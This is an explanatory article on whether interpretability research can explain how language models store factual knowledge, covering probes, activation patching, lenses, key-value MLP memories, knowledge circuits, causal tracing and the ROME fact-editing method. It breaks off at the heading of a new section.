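# Whether interpretability research can fully explain how large language models store knowledge

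## What would a full explanation of a language model's knowledge be?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can name the capital of France without looking it up, although nobody entered that fact by hand. The fact is stored somewhere among billions of numbers that an automatic procedure set during training. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do. *Mechanistic* interpretability tries to do this by examining the model's internal computation. Whether this research can fully explain how models store what they know depends a good deal on what "explain" and "know" mean.

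Training starts from random numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Engineers choose the procedure and the text but not the numbers, and they have no idea in advance what good numbers would look like.

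### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied transformer, has 12 layers and can continue a prompt such as "The capital of France is".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has five. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned for that token in training. From then on it carries one running vector for each word position, and researchers call this the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

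$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of the layers' contributions. This lets researchers examine how much each part of the model added.

Several attention heads produce the $\text{Attn}$ term by moving information from one position to another. Each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. The model makes its prediction at the last position, where the vector initially represents little more than the word "is", and only attention can bring it information about France.

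The $\text{MLP}$ term (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ compares the vector with a few thousand learned patterns, one for each neuron. In the original design, the function $\sigma$ sets negative results to zero. Then $W_2$ adds a fixed vector for each neuron, scaled by how strongly that neuron responded. Many researchers think that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in these layers.

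After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If the model works as it should, " Paris" is among the most probable tokens.

The matrices and token vectors are *parameters*, or weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every prompt. The residual stream and the neurons' responses are *activations*, which the model computes anew each time it runs. The model stores a fact in its parameters and recalls it by using them to compute the right activations. Activations can also carry information from the prompt that conflicts with a stored fact. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked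 it for the capital of Poland. Some attention heads promoted London, which came from the prompt, and others promoted Warsaw, which could only have come from the parameters.

### Tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read information from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran almost 40,000 place names through the Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear map from those vectors to latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in location on names it had not seen. The activations therefore contain the information, but as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, this doesn't show that the model uses it. A model that represented only which country a place is in would also yield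 a decent map, because the probe could learn each country's position during training. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probe's training, its error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probe still did far better than chance, but it had evidently learned some of the geography in training rather than reading it all from the activations.

*Ablation* tests more directly whether a model uses a component. Researchers switch the component off, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what the model can no longer do. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary" with the help of certain attention heads that copy the name across. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that when these heads are ablated, backup heads that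 are normally inactive in the task take over. In one study, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant.

*Activation patching* is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda give this recipe:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save, say, the output of one MLP layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that layer's output with the saved one.
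3. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other layers.

Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so any activation that changes the answer when copied has to do with which landmark is named. Copying from a run with the wrong landmark into a run with the right one shows which activations are necessary for the answer, and copying the other way shows which are enough to restore it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting them one at a time will identify neither, while restoring them one at a time will identify both.

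*Lenses* translate an intermediate state into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) used it on GPT-2 small with 225 prompts about capitals in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

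The logit lens works badly in early layers, where the model's internal coordinates differ from those of its output. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose one changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final state moves for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The team averaged this table over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix per layer, and then read the result through the output vocabulary:

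$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial\, h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \text{readout}(t) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell(t))\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The derivative is averaged over many prompts because on a single prompt it mixes the state's general tendency to make the model say "spider" with effects specific to that prompt. The output is a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

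When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But the technique often fails. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength.

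The J-lens has other limits. It covers only words that are single tokens, its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the directions it picks out account for no more than a tenth of the variation in activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to weighting all positions equally in the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the bad groups, but it is still one linear map per layer. Neel Nanda, who wrote one of the outside commentaries on the original paper, independently replicated some of its findings on a model with public weights.

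The most informative result about stored knowledge comes from an ablation in which the Anthropic team removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At full strength, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the spider one to near zero but barely changed scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell a lot. This suggests that the J-lens is good at showing facts the model is reasoning with but shows much less about how the parameters store them.

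### What "knows" can mean

In the loosest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers one prompt correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) found that most research on stored facts had used this standard. Researchers took a fact from a database, turned it into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and credited the model with knowing the fact if it filled in the blank correctly. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Newer models are inconsistent too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions and found that, in the worst case, a model switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of questions, even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

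A stricter definition of knowledge requires consistency across phrasings, and perhaps across implications as well. For example, a model might not count as knowing that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency to distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. The paper says a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the training text, such as the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The model *knows* the fact if it correctly answers all of four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without first reasoning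 in writing. Letting them reason recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model "encodes" a fact if it succeeds even once but doesn't "know" it if it fails even once. But the failures occur mostly on obscure facts and reversed questions, and models that fail a reversed question can still pick the right answer from a list. An account of where a fact is stored in the parameters would not explain why a model can recall it when asked in one direction but not the other.

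Knowledge can also mean what a probe can read from a model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores a model on a fact such as (France, capital, Paris) by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and counting how often the correct one ranks higher. The ranking can use either the probabilities the model gives to answers or a linear probe on its internal states. Across three open-weight models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the probabilities did, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. But the probe was trained on labelled right and wrong answers to other questions, so it measures knowledge that an outsider can extract, which may be more than the model can ever use.

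Fierro and colleagues adapt five of philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. One requires a true belief to be justified, which they take to mean that the model's inference is at least partly interpretable. Under that definition, whether a model knows anything depends partly on whether someone can explain its inference.

### Four grades of explanation

Explanations of a model's knowledge differ in how much they deliver, and it helps to separate four grades.

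1. Predicting an answer: saying in advance that the model will complete the prompt with "Paris".
2. Naming components whose removal changes the answer.
3. Describing the algorithm that produces the answer, step by step.
4. Doing this for everything the model knows, with no unexplained remainder and in a form people can use.

Anyone can predict, without examining a language model's internals, that it will name Paris as the capital of France. Prediction is harder with obscure facts and odd phrasings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", which would include these harder cases, or to achieve some other practical goal. The second option makes the definition broad, because a researcher who could cleanly delete one fact would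 meet it without being able to explain how the model stores another.

Ablation and patching can provide the second grade of explanation, subject to the backup problem. Barez and colleagues warn that such findings are often incomplete. An experiment may correctly show that a certain MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris but miss other pathways that do part of the same job.

The third grade calls for what Sharkey and colleagues describe as reverse engineering: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. It is easy to think one has arrived too early. "Find the country, then look up its capital" is an algorithm, and it fits what Lv and colleagues saw in GPT-2. But "look up" covers exactly the step in question, namely how the numbers come to give Paris for France and Warsaw for Poland. (Brain scientists likewise separate what a system computes from how its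 tissue does it.)

A full explanation, one of the fourth grade, would have to explain how that step works for every fact, including those nobody thought to ask about.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, all of them public. With enough patience, a person could use them to calculate by hand the probability the model gives " Paris", and could do the same for any other prompt. Because the weights contain all of the model's knowledge, the fourth grade might seem already within reach.

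A model's parameters and activations are not in a form people can use. Someone who worked through the model's entire calculation for a question could not predict its answer to a reworded version without repeating the work. They also wouldn't know which numbers to change to make the model name Lyon as the capital of France without affecting its answer for Germany. Quanta Magazine compares full access to these numbers to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still don't amount to an explanation.

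One way to summarise a network is to divide it into parts and say what each one does, but the parts that engineers built are poor units for this. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things (polysemanticity), that attention heads do the same, and that some representations spread over several layers. A popular hypothesis called superposition is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Researchers train second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these concepts. Even a correct division might produce parts that we can't name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct unit of information that a network reuses across contexts, and they allow that some concepts may have no natural description in human terms.

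## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact?

Between about 2020 and 2023, researchers developed the standard account of how a model looks up a fact, mostly by studying models that were small even then. Newer studies have confirmed some of it and revised the rest. The account covers facts that fit the pattern (subject, relation, object), such as (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). Researchers often call the object an attribute of the subject.

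### From "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple"

Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so at "Music" the model can't yet use "is owned by". Whatever it retrieves about the company at that position, it has to retrieve before it has the question. According to the standard account, recall then goes like this:

1. In the first few layers, attention heads at "Music" bring in information from "Beats". The vector at "Music" can now stand for the company instead of music in general. (Researchers at Google DeepMind described this step in a study of athletes' names.)
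2. MLP layers at the same position add attributes of the company to the residual stream: that it is a business, that it has to do with music, that it is connected with Apple. Researchers call this enrichment.
3. Attention heads at the last position, "by", collect the relation from the words "is owned".
4. In later layers, attention heads at "by" attend to "Music" and extract the attribute that fits the relation. The score for "Apple" rises.

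*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each meaningful direction in the residual stream to a slider that attention heads and MLP layers move up or down. Step 2 moves many of the company's sliders at once, and step 4 picks out the one the question is about.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a mechanism for step 2. They rewrote the formula for an MLP layer neuron by neuron:

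$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i + b$$

The key $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of $W_1$, and the value $v_i$ is its column of $W_2$. The product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the input $x$ matches the key. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches, with negative matches counted as zero. The layer works like a dictionary in which a query can partly match many entries at once.

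Suppose a vector has only four numbers, which stand for "Beats Music", "France", "Apple" and "Paris", and a layer has two neurons and no biases. Here are two ways for it to store the same two facts:

| | Key | Value | Response to Beats Music (1, 0, 0, 0) | Response to France (0, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy version, neuron 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Tidy version, neuron 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
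| Mixed version, neuron 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed version, neuron 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −2) | 1 | 0 (the match is −1) |

In the simplified version, "Beats Music" activates only neuron 1, so the layer outputs 1 × (0, 0, 2, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 2, 0). Adding this to the stream gives (1, 0, 2, 0), which represents both "Beats Music" and "Apple". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which one large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron.

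In the mixed version, Beats Music activates both neurons, and the output is (0, 0, 0, 2) + (0, 0, 2, −2) = (0, 0, 2, 0), as before. The output for France is also unchanged. But neuron 1 now pushes the output towards Paris for both names, and neuron 2 changes Paris to Apple when the name is Beats Music. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would wonder why a neuron for Paris responds to a music company. Training on these two facts could not favour the tidy version, because both versions give the same outputs.

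Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

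The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of words, much as the logit lens does with the residual stream. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best-matching text at most 3.5% of the time. This is thousands of times better than chance but leaves most values unexplained. The layers also retrieved many entries at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from every individual neuron's top word.

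The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and a pattern such as "ends with a time range" isn't a fact. The study makes it plausible that MLP layers could do step 2, but it doesn't show them storing facts.

### Neurons for particular facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an older kind of transformer that can fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence, and 27,738 facts with several phrasings each. To score a neuron on "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised its activation from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of "Dublin":

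$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from basic calculus and means that the score is the drop in probability that ablating the neuron would cause. Dai and colleagues kept only the high-scoring neurons that most phrasings of a fact shared, to remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. That number partly reflects their method, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

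Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed it by about 1%. Some drop was bound to happen because Dai and colleagues had chosen the neurons for this effect. Their test on new sentences from the web is more independent. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland.

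So a few neurons can contribute substantially to recalling one fact. But a 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, and the search covered only MLP neurons at the position of the blank. It would have missed anything in attention heads or at the position of the word "Ireland".

### Following information through the layers

Most of the evidence for the order of the steps comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

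Researchers tested when information reaches the last position by blocking attention from there to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the biggest effect in the middle and upper layers. The drop was 35–45% when they blocked the other words, and was largest in earlier layers. These results suggest that the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does.

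"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured enrichment, the process by which a model adds information about a subject to its internal representation. It used the logit lens, which translates internal representations into words, to find the top 50 words at the subject's last token, then calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Cancelling the output of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

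The third set of experiments concerned extraction. In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the attention heads were doing more than copying the most prominent word there.

One of these results is hard to reconcile with the account. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Some heads contained hundreds of such links. Attention heads therefore appear to store facts too, although most earlier work had looked for facts only in MLP layers.

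### Several routes that add up

Step 4 makes it sound as if the heads at the last position ask for the owner and get the owner. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something messier in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They calculated how much each head added to the score of each word, and how much of that came from each earlier position. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they describe four kinds of contribution:

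- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, with no particular preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last position promote many countries, again without preferring Italy.

Italy gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation add to its score, though most of these contributions would not be enough alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 without checking for 6 directly. The test starts at −1.5, adds 1 if the number is even, and adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, so only multiples of 6 end up above zero.

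Subject heads also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". A model that works like this doesn't need to promote only the right attribute, as long as that attribute gets a larger combined boost than any wrong one.

The same work suggests why models can fail on reversed questions. Training on "Beats Music is owned by Apple" strengthens the route from Beats Music to Apple, but that route doesn't help the model name a company that Apple owns. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect, and their dataset was small and handwritten. They also saw signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

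### How simple is the extraction?

For some relations, the whole journey from the enriched subject to the answer is close to one linear map. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the vector $s$ at the subject's last token, usually from a middle layer, and approximated the final vector $o$, from which the model reads its answer:

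$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is an averaged Jacobian, as in the J-lens, but it is averaged over eight examples of a single relation $r$ instead of a thousand varied prompts. The constant $\beta$ corrects the matrix's estimates of changes, which tend to be too small. If the approximation holds, one matrix for "plays the instrument" should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

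Hernandez and colleagues tried this for 47 relations in GPT-J. In 48% of them, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It did much worse on the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, which fits the idea that early layers add the attributes. They also ran the map backwards to calculate what change to the Miles Davis vector would turn "trumpet" into "guitar", then made it. Such edits tended to work for relations where the map predicted the model well (correlation 0.84).

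The maps can reveal a fact that the model doesn't output. If a prompt includes the false statement "The capital of England is Oslo" twice, GPT-J will almost always complete it with Oslo the third time. Hernandez and colleagues built almost 12,000 prompts of this kind. The model's top answer was correct in 2% of them, but the map, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%.

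Linear methods failed almost entirely on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that a relation's range of possible answers also predicts how well probes on attention heads perform.

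Two similar questions may therefore need quite different explanations. Even where the map works, it describes only how the model extracts a fact from $s$, which by then already contains the link between Miles Davis and the trumpet.

### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to study heads and MLP layers together. They argued that the idea of knowledge neurons may be an oversimplification, and cited work such as *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) for evidence that different types of knowledge often sit in the same areas of a model. They treated the model as a graph of components, cut each connection in turn, and measured the effect on the right answer $o$:

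$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

If $S(e)$ was below a threshold, they left the connection out for good. The connections that survive make up the "knowledge circuit".

Yao and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 medium that used less than 10% of the model's connections but kept over 70% of its performance on the facts used to find them. The share kept ranged widely by topic, from 100% for countries' languages to 20% for the colour of fruits' insides. On new facts, the circuits scored 47% on average, slightly better than the full model's 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. The test was lenient, counting an answer as right if it was anywhere in the top ten. The full model scored zero on new facts about capital cities, so that topic couldn't show how much performance the circuit kept.

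In the worked example, the prompt is "The official language of France is". A relation head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines the two outputs, and from then on "French" is the top-ranked word. Later heads raise its probability further. This matches steps 3 and 4 fairly well, except that "French" had been rising gradually in the ranking since the early layers.

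Circuits can also help to explain mistakes, such as when a model has a fact but fails to extract it. Given the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 builds up both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" by layer 15. An attention head then carries "Malaysian" to the last position, and later layers don't correct the error.

### What newer studies confirm and revise

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order of steps 3 and 4 in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test replaces the state at one prompt's last position with the state from another prompt. If the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second asks for the language of Japan, the replacement usually produces "French" in the middle layers, because the relation has transferred but the country hasn't, and "Japanese" in late layers. The relation began to determine the answer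 10 to 16 layers before the country did. Stricter and looser thresholds gave gaps of 4 to 20 layers, but the order never changed. Copying the vector at the country's own position worked 90–100% of the time from the earliest layers, so the late step is the transfer of country information to the last position.

Step 2 has held up less well. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject's name in the prompt and then restored one part of the model at a time. In GPT and most Llama models, restoring early MLP layers helped most, as the account predicts. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this difference is mixed, because severing those attention layers changed little, and they needed a stronger intervention to get a consistent result. They also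 used only 100 facts per model. Still, a finding about GPT-2 may not hold for every transformer.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examined step 2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. The researchers searched for the layers that a subject's vector has to pass through before the model can answer. On average, the vector was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which is consistent with the standard account. But the vector usually needed several layers, and it could skip at least one layer between them in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. For most facts, an alternative set of layers also worked.

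Hochman and colleagues' results also complicate step 1. Along the main path, they could decode only 13% of full names in Llama and 9% in Qwen, although one might expect a name to be decodable if early attention combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into one representation of a person. Either the model can retrieve facts about someone without first forming a clear representation of the name, or the decoding method misses that representation.

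Researchers still use the key-value view of MLP layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and reaches the conclusion in its title. Researchers have also begun to study how the mechanisms for recalling facts form. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracks knowledge circuits as a model continues training.

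### Knowledge that doesn't fit the pattern

Many facts depend on more than a subject and a relation. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer without a year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. It changes the vector at the player's name, and information about the year also passes directly to the last position. Copying the name's vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt made Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, with little effect on the other candidates. A general "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, accounted for at most about a quarter of this effect. What the model adds to a name's vector during enrichment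 therefore depends on the words before the name, so it can't be one fixed list of attributes.

Vague associations are harder to fit into an account of factual recall. When Geva and colleagues read GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Buddhist", "Thailand" and "Bangkok". No sensible factual relation connects Sukarno to Bangkok, so the vector seems to contain loose associations with the region as well as facts. Hernandez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues studied social biases, but they had to phrase them as facts, such as (doctor, has gender, man). A fill-in-the-blank test of such a fact captures only one answer to one question, and would miss any effect the same association might have on the tone of a story about a doctor.

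Agarwal found the same relation-first order in some skills, namely forming past tenses, forming plurals and naming opposites. Each of these tasks can be written as a blank to fill. Yao and colleagues found that extra attention heads join the circuit when the prompt includes worked examples. When they ablated these heads, GPT-2's score on forming comparatives such as "smaller" fell from 62 to 33.

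But almost all of these experiments use short prompts with a single correct answer, score only the answer's first word or token, and exclude the cases that the model gets wrong. Even a question that needs two facts in a row, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, takes more than the four steps. The steps are even further from explaining how a model recalls a procedure, such as how to fix a bug in a program, because there is no subject whose last token could gather the relevant attributes, and no single next word would show that the model had recalled them.

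## Is a fact stored in one place?

If an MLP layer works like a dictionary, each fact might be stored in one layer or a few neurons, where a researcher could find and change it. Much of the evidence comes from attempts to edit facts, because a fact stored in one place should be easy to change there.

### Tracing a fact with noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that takes three runs of the model. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it goes like this:

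1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The vectors no longer identify the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, at one position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and let the later layers run as usual.

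The score for each state is the probability it wins back:

$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Researchers tracing MLP layers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method is better at identifying a region of the model than a single layer.

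Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model do what later work called enrichment, and they conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this, they tried to write false facts into a single layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the matrix $W_2$ of one MLP layer as a memory. The key $k$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the output $W_2k$. (In the neuron-by-neuron view, each neuron had a key of its own.)

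Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME gets the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W_2 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_2k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

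Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives the intended output, $W_2k_* + (v_* - W_2k_*) = v_*$. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which neurons tend to be active together, and using its inverse reduces the change's effect on patterns used for other facts.

The mixed two-neuron layer that stored facts about Beats Music and France shows how this works. Beats Music activates both neurons, (1, 1), and France activates only neuron 1, (1, 0). An edit that makes the layer output Paris for Beats Music too would change the output for France if it were spread evenly over both neurons. But with $C$ computed from these two patterns, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0, 1), so the edit changes only neuron 2, whose value goes from (0, 0, 2, −2) to (0, 0, 0, 0). The layer now outputs (0, 0, 0, 2) for both names, as it already did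 for France. In a real layer, far more patterns overlap, so ROME can only keep the changes to other outputs small.

When 7,500 false facts were edited into GPT-2, the new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan didn't change. Editing "knowledge neurons" instead made the new answer more probable in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

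Later editing methods extend the idea. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that a sample of existing knowledge doesn't use. SERAC leaves the original weights alone and sends relevant questions to a separate memory, which shows that a model's answer can be changed without altering the place where the old fact is stored.

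### Where tracing points and where editing works

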